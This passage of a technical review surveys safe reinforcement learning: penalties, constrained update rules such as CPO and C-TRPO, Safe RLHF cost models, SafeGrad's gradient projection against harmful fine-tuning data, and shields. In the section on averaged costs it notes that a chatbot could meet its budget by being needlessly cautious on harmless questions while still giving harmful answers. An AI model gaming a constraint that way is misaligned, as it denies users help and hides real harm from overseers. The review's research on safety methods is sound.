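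CSPO is also a Lagrangian method. When the agent is over budget, CSPO adds a correction, which is smaller where the cost is more sensitive to changes in the policy because a large one would overshoot. It stayed within budget on all nine tasks. Belouadah's group also counted how often each method was over budget after the first 30 percent of training, and reports a consistently low rate for CSPO. However, CSPO's designers chose the strength of the correction separately for speed and navigation tasks.

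Hazra's group likewise reports that its own method did best. Its smoothed penalty had the fewest violations overall in two sets of tasks and came close to the best in a third, while some projection methods earned more reward but went over budget. Results like these are a poor basis for ranking the two families, because each new method wins in a comparison run by its own designers. The tests also measure agents on the tasks they were trained for, so they show how well a method meets a budget but provide little evidence about whether safe behaviour carries over to other tasks.

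### Safety budgets for language models

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and training rewards the chatbot for answers the reward model scores highly. That single score has to combine helpfulness and safety, which can conflict. For example, when a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful but less safe than a refusal.

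*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated helpfulness from harmlessness. Annotators ranked answers once for each, and also labelled each answer safe or unsafe after checking it for 14 categories of harm. The helpfulness ranking trained a reward model. The harmlessness ranking and the safety labels trained a cost model, which gives harmful answers positive scores and harmless ones negative scores. The chatbot was then trained to maximize reward subject to a limit on average cost, using a multiplier that weighted cost against reward and changed during training.

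*Safe RLHF* fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, a small open chatbot, in three rounds. After the first round, it added prompts that had provoked unsafe answers. Human evaluators judged the result both more helpful and less harmful than the original. The method also balanced the two aims better than training with a fixed weight. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extended the approach to models that accept images, and reports a better balance of helpfulness and safety than the methods it was compared with.

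Adjusting a multiplier while training a language model takes a lot of computation, because each new value changes what the model is training towards. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows how to calculate the multiplier before training. Since a KL penalty yields a formula for the best policy at any multiplier, developers can sample answers from the reference model, score them for reward and safety, and solve for the multiplier that just meets the target. In the delivery example with β = 2, they could use only the reference policy's trips to calculate that a multiplier of about 1.8 leads to the fast route on a quarter of deliveries.

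The model then trains once with that weight fixed. This answers much of the objection to fixed weights, because the weight comes from a stated target instead of trial and error. Huang's group calculated weights from 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The safety gains after training were close to the predicted ones.

In *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the one-shot method on seven safety targets and found that it tended to fall short of the low ones and overshoot the high ones. The method's formula assumes that the model can represent any distribution over answers, which a real network can't do exactly. Their version recalculates the multiplier after each pass through the training data, using answers from the current model. It tracked all seven targets more closely and produced more helpful models at the same level of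 safety. When they added a second constraint, on humour, the gain in helpfulness shrank from 1.11 under mild requirements to −0.02 under the strictest.

In the main tests, each group measured safety with the cost model it had used in training. The results therefore show that training can reach a chosen score, but an answer with a good score may still be harmful. Huang and his coauthors prove that mistakes in the cost model shift the true level of safety by a proportional amount, but they measure those mistakes on the reference model's answers, which may differ considerably from the trained model's.

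Pandit and colleagues give examples of such mistakes by the cost model from *Safe RLHF*. The model rated an answer unsafe that only told a novelist that a character can't realistically pick a lock without a lockpick. It also rated a refusal unsafe, apparently because the refusal contained words like "dangerous" and "unethical". These mistakes happen partly because the model learns from rankings. Even when two answers are both harmless, ranking them pushes one towards a higher cost. Five answers to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. Pandit's group trained a cost model on labels alone, and it agreed with human judgments about 92 percent of the time. Human evaluators preferred the resulting chatbot about 60 percent of the time.

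### When safe answers offset unsafe ones

Dai and his coauthors wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less, but they judged this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. Because harmless answers have negative costs, very safe answers can offset harmful ones. Suppose a chatbot gives nine answers with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 10. The average is −0.8, which meets a limit of zero, so the multiplier falls even though one answer in ten is seriously harmful. The chatbot could also lower its average by being needlessly cautious on harmless questions, without changing the harmful answer.

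Pandit's group makes a related criticism of Lagrangian methods. They argue that safety must be guaranteed case by case because some users try to trick chatbots into unsafe answers. But their own penalty also applies to the average cost. They argue that a limit on every answer would make training depend on the single worst violation, which they consider brittle.

Rectified policy optimization, which Peng and colleagues proposed in 2024, replaces negative costs with zero before averaging, so that safe answers to some prompts can't offset an unsafe answer to another. In the example above, the average becomes 1 instead of −0.8, and only a safer tenth answer can lower it. The drawback is that this average can never be below zero. If the limit is zero, no policy can satisfy Slater's condition, which requires an average strictly below the limit, and an ordinary multiplier can only stay the same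 or rise.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two other responses. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on expected cost with a guarantee that holds with high probability. RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, not just the average. The paper's own method, LARA, doesn't change the model's weights and instead applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model generates its answer. This avoids retraining, but the main argument for putting safety in the objective no longer applies, because the model never learns to avoid unsafe answers.

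## The case for putting safety in the update rule

Each training update uses a batch of experience to make a small change to the policy's parameters. Supporters of putting safety in the update rule want to check each change before making it and allow only those that keep the policy within its safety limits. Training uses the reward to choose among the allowed changes, but no amount of reward makes a forbidden one acceptable. If the policy starts out safe and every update keeps it safe, it is safe throughout training, which matters for a robot that learns among people instead of in a simulator.

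The argument assumes that developers can tell whether an update is safe before making it. In practice they can only estimate this, and the methods differ mainly in how they handle errors in the estimate.

### A step that respects the budget

CPO, Achiam and colleagues' method, searches for each new policy within both the cost limit and a trust region of size δ. The trust region is needed because a batch of experience comes from the current policy and gives poor estimates for policies that behave very differently, so one large update can ruin a neural network policy.

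Let Δ be the change in the parameters. For a small change, the reward rises by about g·Δ and the cost by about b·Δ, where g and b are the gradients of reward and cost. Let c be the current cost minus the budget, which is negative when there is slack. The matrix H describes how quickly the KL divergence grows as the parameters move. Each update then solves this problem:

maximize g·Δ subject to c + b·Δ ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ

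To solve it, attach a multiplier ν to the cost limit and a multiplier μ to the trust region, then set the derivative of the resulting Lagrangian to zero. This gives:

Δ = (1/μ) H⁻¹(g − νb)

The value of μ scales the step to fit the trust region. The value of ν is zero if the step would meet the budget without it, and otherwise just large enough to bring the step within the budget.

Suppose a policy has two parameters and H is the identity matrix, so the trust region is a circle of radius √(2δ). Let g = (1, 1), b = (0, 1), c = 0 and δ = 0.005, which makes the radius 0.1. Without the cost constraint, the best step follows g and is about (0.071, 0.071). This step raises the cost because it increases the second parameter, the only one that affects cost. With the constraint, the second parameter can't increase, so the best step is (0.1, 0), with ν = 1 and μ = 10. The predicted gain in reward falls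 from 0.141 to 0.1, and the step leaves the predicted cost unchanged.

The step also depends on how much of the budget is left. If the policy is 0.05 under budget, the best step is about (0.087, 0.05), which uses up the slack. If the policy is 0.06 over budget, the best step is (0.08, −0.06), which removes the excess and still gains some reward. If it is more than 0.1 over, no step inside the trust region can bring it back within budget. CPO then drops the reward from the update and takes the step that reduces the cost most, (0, −0.1).

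Each CPO step also follows the gradient of a penalized reward, g − νb. But CPO calculates ν from scratch at every update, so ν doesn't lag as a Lagrange multiplier can. Suppose the unsafe direction becomes more rewarding and g changes to (1, 3). CPO's ν immediately rises to 3, and the step is still (0.1, 0). With a fixed weight of 1, the step would be about (0.045, 0.089), and the cost would rise.

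Achiam's group tested this on a simulated four-legged robot, which earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower strip. With a fixed penalty coefficient of 1, the robot earned a high reward but violated the constraint heavily. With a coefficient of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. CPO held violations close to the limit. A Lagrangian method kept roughly to the limit until the robot learned to run, about 350 iterations into training. Violations then spiked because the multiplier could not rise quickly enough.

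### Why updates still break the budget

CPO treats reward and cost as straight lines near the current policy, but they usually curve. Suppose the delivery agent takes the fast route on 20 percent of trips, and a parameter θ sets that probability through the S-shaped formula used earlier. The slope of the curve at this point is 0.16, so the linear estimate allows θ to rise by about 0.31 before the agent reaches its budget of 25 percent. But the curve gets steeper as θ rises, so the agent takes the fast route on 25.5 percent of trips after the update.

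CPO catches some of these errors with a line search, which shortens the step until a more accurate estimate of the new cost is within budget. That estimate still uses the states the old policy visited, and the new policy may visit different ones. Such estimates match the true value and its gradient at the current policy, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, but they can be wrong further away.

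Achiam's group proved that the expected cost after one update is at most d + √(2δ)γε/(1 − γ)², where d is the cost limit, γ is the discount factor, and ε is the largest change in expected future cost, across all states, from following the new policy for a single step. With the settings in their experiments, γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, the bound allows a violation of up to about 5,600ε. Their four-legged robot had a cost limit of 10, so an ε of only 0.01 would allow a cost of about 66. They also derived an update that provably never exceeds the limit, but its steps are too small to be practical.

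Sampling adds further error. Suppose the delivery agent takes the fast route on exactly 25 percent of trips and estimates that share from 100 deliveries. About one time in five, it will count 21 or fewer fast trips. The estimate will then show at least four percentage points of slack, and the update may move the agent to 29 percent. For a simulated humanoid, Achiam's group collected 50,000 steps per update, which is only 50 full-length episodes.

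"Constrained Policy Optimization" leaves a margin for error by having CPO limit the cost plus the predicted chance of soon entering an unsafe state. This margin made up for almost all of the approximation error, but it depends on a second learned model, which can also be wrong.

### Keeping the policy away from its limit

*Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2024) gives another reason why CPO overshoots. Its cost constraint has no effect until the policy is close to the limit, so the policy can move straight toward the limit and then oscillate around it.

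Projection-based CPO (PCPO) takes the best step for reward and then moves the policy back to the nearest point within budget. In the two-parameter example, the reward step goes to (0.071, 0.071) and the projection brings it back to (0.071, 0). The result is safe to the same approximation as CPO's step of (0.1, 0) but gains less reward. Ramirez and colleagues point out that projection relies on mathematical structure that modern deep learning problems often lack.

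Milosevic's group instead changed the shape of the trust region. Their method, C-TRPO, adds a barrier to the KL divergence, and it grows without limit as the new policy's cost approaches the budget. One version of the barrier is x − log x − 1, where x is the fraction of the current slack left after the update. The barrier is 0.19 for an update that uses half the slack and 1.4 for one that uses 90 percent.

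If we ignore the KL term and the trust region allows a barrier of 0.19, each update can use up half the remaining slack. A delivery agent that takes the fast route on 10 percent of trips, with a budget of 25 percent, has 15 percentage points of slack, so it can move to 17.5 percent. Later updates can take it to 21.25 percent, then about 23.1 percent, and so on, approaching the budget but never crossing it.

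Milosevic's group proved that, in the limit of very small updates, a policy that starts within budget stays within it and converges to the best reward available there. The proof assumes exact gradients and a model flexible enough to represent every policy. If several policies tie for best, training converges to the one closest to the starting policy, as measured by the modified divergence. That policy reaches no more of its cost limits than the best reward requires. The result shows that an update rule can determine which of several equally good policies training finds, which the equivalence theorems left open.

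In practice, C-TRPO has to estimate costs and sometimes goes over budget. It then stops optimizing for reward until the cost falls to 80 percent of the budget. In experiments, adding noise to its cost estimates increased violations.

They measured safety during training by cost regret, which adds up the amount by which the expected cost exceeded the budget in each training round. The results below are for five of their eight tasks.

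| Task | CPO | PCPO | C-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, speed limit | 1,324 | 251 | 244 |
| One-legged robot, speed limit | 3,568 | 1,423 | 1,056 |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 117 | 56 | 186 |
| Race car, circle | 2,247 | 4,060 | 1,466 |
| Car, buttons | 6,067 | 7,334 | 6,300 |

C-TRPO had less regret than CPO on six of the eight tasks, though by less than 3 percent on two of them. PCPO was much safer than CPO on the speed tasks, but it earned a reward of only 1,710 with the four-legged robot, compared with 3,107 for CPO. None of the three methods stayed within budget throughout training on any of these tasks, so the guarantee that motivates this approach did not hold in practice.

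C-TRPO also scales poorly to large networks. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025), by the same researchers, proposes C3PO, a method that needs less computation. C3PO roughly follows the central path, the sequence of solutions that a barrier method passes through as its barrier weakens. It penalizes each update for using more than a fixed share of the remaining slack, 5 percent in the experiments. A delivery agent with 15 percentage points of slack could use up to 0.75 points in one update without penalty.

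C3PO is hard to place in either family because its penalty is part of the loss but enforces a limit on each update. A large enough penalty gives the same update as the hard limit would. With a cost limit of 25, C3PO finished training over the limit on two of eight tasks, compared with five for CPO. But it exceeded the limit by more on those two tasks, with costs of about 53 and 38, while CPO's highest cost was about 34.

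Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also combine a penalty with a trust region, to handle policies that start so far over budget that no allowed step can bring them back. They prove that an idealized version of their method never makes the violation worse, whatever policy it starts from.

### Removing the unsafe part of a gradient

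Language models are usually too large for CPO's calculations, but developers can apply a simpler version of the same idea. Some companies let customers fine-tune a chatbot on their own data, and a few harmful examples in that data can undo the model's safety training. At each step, developers can compare the gradient u from the customer's task with the gradient s from a small set of trusted safety examples. Training subtracts a multiple of each gradient from the parameters, so if u·s is negative, learning the customer's task makes the model less safe.

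Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, remove the conflicting part. When u·s is negative, they replace u with:

u′ = u − (u·s / |s|²) s

The new gradient u′ is at right angles to s, so a small step along it leaves the safety loss unchanged. The update rule then adds ρs, where ρ is a fixed weight, to make the model safer.

Suppose u = (1, −3) and s = (1, 1). Then u·s = −2 and |s|² = 2, so u′ = (1, −3) + (1, 1) = (2, −2). With ρ = 1, the final gradient is (3, −1). The weighted sum u + 2s gives the same result, so projection is again equivalent to a penalty whose weight changes at every step. If the gradient from the customer's data were three times as large, projection would remove three times as much. A fixed weight of 2 would then give (5, −7), which makes the model less safe.

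Yi's group found that this conflict grew with the share of harmful data. With harmless data, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients was 0.02, so they barely interacted. The cosine fell to −0.05 when a quarter of the examples were harmful and to −0.16 when all were.

One test of SafeGrad used a small open model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples from a customer, with 100 safety examples available for protection. When a quarter of the customer's examples were harmful, ordinary fine-tuning produced a model that answered 53.8 percent of harmful requests unsafely. Mixing the safety examples into the data reduced that rate to 37.5 percent, and alternating between the two datasets reduced it to 44.5 percent. SafeGrad reduced it to 4.2 percent, with almost no loss of accuracy on the customer's task. When only 5 percent of the customer's examples were harmful, simple mixing did as well as SafeGrad,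 at about 3 percent.

Projection may not explain the whole difference, because SafeGrad also uses a different safety loss. SafeGrad trains the model to match the original model's full output distribution on harmful requests, while the methods that mix or alternate data train it only on example refusals.

*NeuronGuard* (2026) reports that the customer's gradient and the safety gradient conflict in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps. It projects only one of them, chosen at random, so that neither goal always takes priority. This weakens the protection, because a strict safety constraint has to favour safety. In the example above, projecting s instead of u gives a combined gradient of (2.2, −2.6), and a small step along it makes the model less safe.

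Developers can use the same technique to protect capabilities from safety training. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that safety training often makes models worse at other things. They calculate gradients on small sets of general tasks, such as reasoning and coding, and remove the part of each safety update that lies along those directions. They criticize KL penalties for shrinking the whole update without removing the part that harms capabilities. In a two-stage safety training process, their method raised the average gain across safety and capability tests from 34 to 43 percent on one model and from 20 to 33 percent on another.

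Sun's group acknowledges that this protection is only approximate. For example, a policy might start on the edge of a circular safe region of radius 1 and move 0.1 at each step at right angles to the line from the centre, which is the direction a projected gradient allows. The first step takes it to a distance of 1.005, which hardly matters, but the errors add up, and after 100 steps it is 1.41 from the centre. A safety term like SafeGrad's ρs would pull it back, but projection alone would not.

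### Weight decay in the loss and in the update

Most of these comparisons change several things at once. Weight decay is a cleaner test of whether it matters where a constraint is placed. This standard deep learning technique pulls a network's weights towards zero, which tends to improve performance on new data. Developers can apply it directly in the update or add it to the loss as a penalty of (λ/2)w² on each weight w, where λ is the strength of the decay.

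Under plain gradient descent with step size η, adding an L2 penalty to the objective is equivalent to shrinking the weights in the update rule. The penalty adds λw to the gradient g, so the new weight is w − η(g + λw). This equals (1 − ηλ)w − ηg, which is the result of shrinking the weight directly.

Most large networks use Adam, an optimizer that gives each weight its own step size. Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of the gradient's square. Leaving out some small corrections, the two versions are:

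- Decay in the loss: w ← w − ηm/√v, where m and v are averages for g + λw.
- Decay in the update (AdamW): w ← w − η(m/√v + λw), where m and v are averages for g alone.

Suppose two weights both equal 1 and λ = 0.01. The data gradient alternates between 10 and −10 for the first weight and between 0.1 and −0.1 for the second, so it averages zero for both. With decay in the loss, Adam divides the decay gradient of 0.01 by about 10 for the first weight and about 0.1 for the second. The first shrinks by about 0.001η per step and the second by about 0.1η, a hundred times as fast. With AdamW, both shrink by 0.01η. Plain gradient descent also shrinks both by 0.01η, whether the decay is in the loss or the update rule.

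Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter introduced AdamW in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2019). On image classification, they found that it reduced test error by about 15 percent relative to Adam with the penalty in the loss. AdamW also had lower test error at similar training loss, so the improvement did not come only from fitting the training data better. It is now a standard optimizer for language models.

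Later work found that the two versions of weight decay solve different problems. In *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (2024), Shuo Xie and Zhiyuan Li proved that if AdamW converges when training on the full dataset, it converges to a solution that minimizes the original loss subject to every weight staying between −1/λ and 1/λ. The bound arises because Adam's step size is about η when the gradient keeps the same sign, and the decay step, ηλw, balances it when w reaches ±1/λ.

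Suppose a network has one weight, its loss is ½(w − 5)², and λ = 0.5. With the penalty in the loss, training settles where (w − 5) + 0.5w = 0, at about 3.33. With AdamW, it settles at the limit of 2. Multiplying the original loss by ten, without changing λ, moves the penalized solution to 4.76, but AdamW still stops at 2. The same decay term acts as a fixed penalty in the loss but as a hard limit in the update.

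A similar result holds for Muon, a newer optimizer that updates whole matrices of weights at once. Lizhang Chen, Jonathan Li and Qiang Liu show in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) that Muon with this kind of weight decay limits each matrix's spectral norm, which is the most the matrix can stretch an input. The limit is again 1/λ.

These results show that where a term is added can matter even when the term is identical, but they are only indirect evidence about safety. The test images came from the same source as the training images, so the improvement in test error was not measured under distribution shift. A model with small weights can also still behave unsafely. The limits on weights can also be loose, since with a common setting of λ = 0.1, AdamW allows weights of up to 10, while most weights in a language model are far below 1. AdamW's advantage therefore probably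 comes more from shrinking weights evenly during training than from the final limit.

The rescaling, however, affects safety terms just as it affects weight decay. If developers add a safety penalty to the loss and train with Adam, the penalty's effective strength varies across parameters, depending on the usual size of each one's gradients. Rescaling can also undo a projection. Yi's group trained with AdamW, which rescales the gradient after SafeGrad has corrected it. In the earlier example, the corrected gradient (3, −1) makes the model safer. If Adam divides the first component by 4 and the second by 1, the result is (0.75, −1), which makes the model slightly less safe.

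### Separate safety steps in a racing simulator

Cao and Borrelli (2026) ran a comparison similar to the weight decay test, but with a safety term, in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*. They trained a network to imitate an expert racing driver that sometimes broke the track limits. A safety filter could find the safe action closest to any action the network proposed.

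In the penalty version, Adam minimized the sum of an imitation loss and a weighted safety loss, which measured how far the network's actions were from safe ones. In the interleaved version, Adam took a step on the imitation loss alone, and then plain gradient descent took up to eight steps that moved the network's actions towards safe ones. The researchers tested both versions without the filter.

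At a safety weight of 10, the interleaved version broke the limits in 1.0 percent of test episodes, compared with 15.3 percent for plain imitation. The penalty version did best at a weight of 0.1, where it broke them in 5.8 percent. All three had nearly the same lap times. But the interleaved version also needed a suitable weight, since it broke the limits in 12.7 percent of episodes at weights of 1 or less.

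The closest match to the weight decay test is a version that takes only one separate safety step per update. At a weight of 10, it broke the limits in 11.7 percent of episodes, compared with 20.7 percent for the penalty. But one of the six penalty runs accounted for almost half of the penalty's violations, and without that run the penalty's rate would have been 12.7 percent. Separating the steps clearly made the car faster, but the evidence that separation alone made it safer is weak. Most of the improvement in safety came from taking more safety steps and recalculating the nearest safe actions before each one. When the penalty version used the filter equally often, its violation rate fell to 5.7 percent, with slower laps.

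Cao and Borrelli also give a theoretical reason to prefer separate steps. They prove that no finite weight on a squared penalty reaches the best safe policy if a less safe one would imitate the expert better. The same flaw left the delivery agent at 27 percent under a squared penalty. But their guarantees for separate steps assume that each step moves the network's actions fairly directly towards safety. In the racing task, the filter changed the action in only 6 to 7.5 percent of the states used for safety steps, and most of each correction's effect fell on states that needed none.

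The safety steps helped largely by changing the training data. The network's driving determined which situations it collected data on, and the safety steps changed that driving early in training. New networks trained by plain imitation broke the limits in 3.6 percent of episodes when their data came from an interleaved run, compared with 30.6 percent when it came from a plain imitation run. A method that learns from a fixed dataset would not get this benefit. The guarantees also cover only the states in the training data, so Cao and Borrelli still recommend a filter as a fallback when the policy is in use.

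## The case for removing unsafe actions

Update rules such as CPO's are designed to keep the policy itself safe, but errors in their estimates sometimes produce an unsafe policy. A shield checks each action just before the agent executes it, so the policy itself doesn't have to be safe. Supporters of shielding argue that developers don't need to penalize an action the agent can't execute, and so don't have to search for the right penalty weight.

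The guarantee also doesn't depend on how developers trained the policy. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) contrasts this with constrained reinforcement learning, which is safe only if training has converged. A working shield protects an untrained network as well as a fully trained one, so developers only have to verify the shield, which can be much simpler than the network.

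### Computing a shield

A shield has to look further ahead than the next move. Suppose a cart moves along a track of six cells, one cell per step, with a drop after cell 6. Once the cart brakes, it rolls two more cells before it stops. If the shield acted only when the next move would take the cart over the edge, it would act in cell 6, but the cart has to brake by cell 4 to stop in time.

Alshiekh and colleagues give a procedure that finds such points automatically:

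1. Developers write the safety rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language that adds terms such as "always" and "next" to ordinary logic. The cart's rule is that it is always on the track. Rules can also involve timing, such as "whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". Software turns the rule into an automaton, a set of states that records whether events so far have broken it.
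2. Developers write an abstract model of the environment. For the cart, this includes its cell, whether it is moving and how far it rolls after braking, but not its cargo or its reward. The model can be coarse, but it has to allow for everything the real environment might do that affects safety.
3. Software combines the rule and the model into a game between the agent and the environment. The agent chooses actions, and the environment chooses any outcome that the model allows. The agent wins if the rule is never broken.
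4. Software finds the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can stay safe whatever the environment does.
5. In each of these states, the shield allows only the actions that are certain to keep the agent in the winning region.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains the fourth step, which works backwards from a list of unsafe states. It adds every state from which the environment can force the agent into a state on the list, and repeats this until there is nothing left to add. For the cart, the first pass adds the state of moving in cell 6, because the cart goes over the edge whether or not it brakes. The second pass adds moving in cell 5, because the cart will still be rolling when it reaches cell 6. The third pass adds nothing, because a cart in cell 4 can brake and stop in cell 6. The shield therefore leaves the agent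 free in cells 1 to 3 and allows only braking in cell 4.

Suppose the track is sometimes wet, and the cart rolls three cells when it is. In the game, the environment can always choose a wet track, so the shield makes the cart brake by cell 3, no matter how rare wet tracks are.

Alshiekh's group applied the procedure to a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. The valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since the next three seconds could add 6 litres. The group also tested shields on a robot in a grid, a simulated car and a video game. The shielded agents performed at least as well as the unshielded ones and usually learned faster, and the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training.

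In some environments every action carries risk, so no shield can guarantee safety. Könighofer's group describes shields that allow an action if the risk of an accident within some number of steps does not exceed a threshold. The calculation assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards, but it may not. Suppose the threshold is 10 percent over four steps, and a risky action has a 10 percent chance of causing an accident each time. The shield allows the action at every step, because the agent could be careful afterwards. An agent that takes it all four times has a 34 percent chance of an accident.

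### Masking, replacement and projection

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) distinguishes three ways to keep an agent from executing an unsafe action. Suppose the delivery agent also chooses its speed, and the shield allows at most 20 km/h near a school. Without the shield, the agent would drive at 35 km/h.

- Masking lets the agent choose only from speeds of 20 or below.
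- Replacement swaps 35 for another safe action, either one picked at random or a fixed fallback such as stopping.
- Projection changes 35 to the closest safe speed, which is 20.

Masking can be slow because the shield must work out a large set of safe actions before every choice. With replacement, the shield only has to check the proposed action and have one safe alternative ready. Projection stays closest to the agent's proposal, but it needs a measure of distance between actions, and there may be no sensible distance between "turn left" and "brake". It also makes the agent spend a disproportionate share of its training at the limit of what the shield allows.

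Krasowski's group compared the methods on two simulated balancing tasks, a pendulum and a small drone, with five learning algorithms. All three methods kept the agent safe. Replacement performed best on average, even though it is comparatively simple. Performance improved further when the agent also received a penalty each time the shield intervened, so a penalty can help the agent learn even if it isn't needed for safety.

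### Whether a shield limits performance

Contrary to a common objection, a shield doesn't have to interfere with learning or leave the agent with less reward than it could safely earn. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* for a perfect filter, which replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and never changes a safe action. An action counts as safe if it is certain to keep the agent in states from which it can avoid failure forever.

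The theorem treats the filter as part of the environment. The agent proposes actions, and this filtered environment responds to whatever the filter lets through. The theorem guarantees that the agent never fails during training, whatever algorithm it uses, and that an algorithm that converges in ordinary environments also converges in the filtered one. It also guarantees that if a policy's reward is within ε of the best possible in the filtered environment, running that policy through the same filter gives a reward within ε of the best that any safe policy can earn.

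The last part holds because every proposal has the same effect as some safe action, so no filtered policy can beat the best safe policy. The agent can match that policy because every safe action is still available. The theorem's comparison is only with policies that never fail, so it doesn't guarantee the delivery agent the reward of 7 available under an average budget.

The theorem makes several assumptions besides some technical conditions:

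- A perfect filter exists and doesn't change over time.
- Every training episode starts in a state from which the agent can stay safe.
- The environment's dynamics and rewards don't change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- Developers use the same filter in deployment as in training.

The first condition is the hardest to meet. A filter that is too cautious can still keep the agent safe, but it may block actions that the best safe policy needs. Exact methods for computing the filter work only up to about six continuous state variables. Oh's group used the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, whose robots have more than 40 observation variables, so they trained neural networks to approximate a perfect filter.

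They tested two versions of the filter on a simulated car. One relied on a network's estimate of whether the car was safe. The other simulated the car taking the proposed action and then following a fallback policy. It allowed the action only if the car could reach a known safe state, such as a stop. The simulation-based filter had no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. The estimate-based filter had some, but fewer than CPO or an unfiltered agent whose episodes ended after a violation. Both filtered agents earned at least as much reward as these alternatives.

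The counts cover only the training of the driving policy, not the earlier reinforcement learning in a simulator that Oh's group used to build the filters. Checking actions by simulation also works best when the simulator is accurate, which is easier to achieve for a simulated car than for a real one.

Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) warn in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* that shielding can lead to a worse policy even when the shield has perfect information about safety. This seems to contradict the theorem, but they are describing a different training procedure. In their procedure, the agent samples actions until the shield accepts one, and training then treats that action as if the policy had chosen it without a shield. In the procedure Oh's group analyses, training uses the action the agent proposed and treats any correction as part of the environment's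 response.

Yang's group suggests multiplying the probability of each action by the probability that it is safe, then rescaling so the results sum to 1. Suppose the delivery agent proposes each route half the time, and the fast route is safe with probability 0.2 while the slow route is always safe. The shielded policy then takes the fast route on 0.1/0.6, or about 17 percent, of trips. Training can follow gradients through this calculation, so it accounts for the shield's effect. But unsafe actions are still possible, so the method also adds a safety penalty to the loss. In the group's experiments, neither part was enough alone.

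### When different proposals have the same effect

Even when a shield leaves the best safe policy available, it can make that policy harder to find. Suppose the delivery agent's reward near the school is −(v − 15)², where v is its actual speed, so the best speed is 15 km/h. The shield reduces any proposed speed above 20 km/h to 20. Whether the agent proposes 30, 35 or 50, it drives at 20 and gets a reward of −25. A small change to any of these proposals doesn't change the reward, so training gets no signal to lower the proposal, even though driving at 15 would be better.

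Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, they compare making the projection part of the environment, as in Oh's theorem, with making it the last layer of the policy network, so that training computes gradients through it.

If the projection is in the environment, the critic learns to predict the reward for each proposed speed. A perfect critic predicts −25 for every proposed speed above 20, so its slope there is zero. If the projection is in the policy, the critic's input is only the actual speed, and at 20 it can predict that the reward falls by 10 for each extra km/h. But the actual speed is min(u, 20), where u is the proposed speed, and this function has zero slope when u is above 20. The chain rule multiplies the two slopes, −10 and 0, so the slope with respect to u is also zero.

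The problem is worse when the projection is part of the policy, because the projection's slope in the flat region is exactly zero, however poor the critic is. When the filter is in the environment, the critic always has some error, which can leave a slope that helps the agent escape. But if an action has several parts, such as speed and steering, the gradient disappears only in the directions that the projection cancels out, so the agent may still learn to steer.

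Markgraf's group proves that the best achievable reward is the same whether the projection is in the environment or in the policy. For some algorithms with randomized policies, even the training updates are identical. Differences appear with deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in a given situation. The group tested these policies on a pendulum, a drone and a navigation task. Without further changes, placing the projection in the environment worked clearly better on the drone and navigation tasks, where several runs with the projection in the policy failed to converge.

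Adding a penalty for the distance between the proposed and executed actions largely fixed this. In the speed example, the penalty is larger at 35 than at 30, so training to reduce it pushes the proposal lower. The researchers tried two versions with the projection in the policy. One penalized the distance at the current step, and the other trained a second critic to predict future penalties as well. On each task, at least one of them matched or beat the environment version with its own penalty. The second critic worked better on the balancing tasks, where the best actions tended to be well inside the safe set. The simpler penalty had an advantage in navigation, where the best actions for the task were usually outside it. Placing the projection in the policy took 2 to 10 times as much computation.

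Goodall and Belardinelli describe a related problem in Safety Gym. An agent trained only for reward tries to take the shortest path, even when it runs through a hazard, and the shield brakes the robot. The agent then tries again, so the robot makes little progress. They suspect this conflict explains why their shielded agents' rewards varied so widely. Adding penalties to the agent's training made the results more stable.

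These findings weaken the claim that blocked actions need no deterrent. The agent can be safe without one, but it may learn poorly and keep proposing actions that the shield has to block. Those proposals become dangerous if someone removes the shield.

### What a shield needs to know

A shield with a formal guarantee needs a model of the environment, and the guarantee holds only if the model is right. Krasowski and colleagues say that provably safe methods can't be used where no suitable model is available. Alshiekh's group calls the need for a model the main downside of shielding, but considers it unavoidable when which actions are safe depends on the state of the environment.

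Building the model takes expertise. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents software that computes shields and connects them to standard training programs. Pranger and Könighofer describe the model as the main remaining requirement. Their software currently handles only small state spaces. According to Könighofer and colleagues, the most advanced methods can handle billions of states, but real applications may need far more. Goodall and Belardinelli use a learned model instead, so their guarantee is probabilistic rather than strict.

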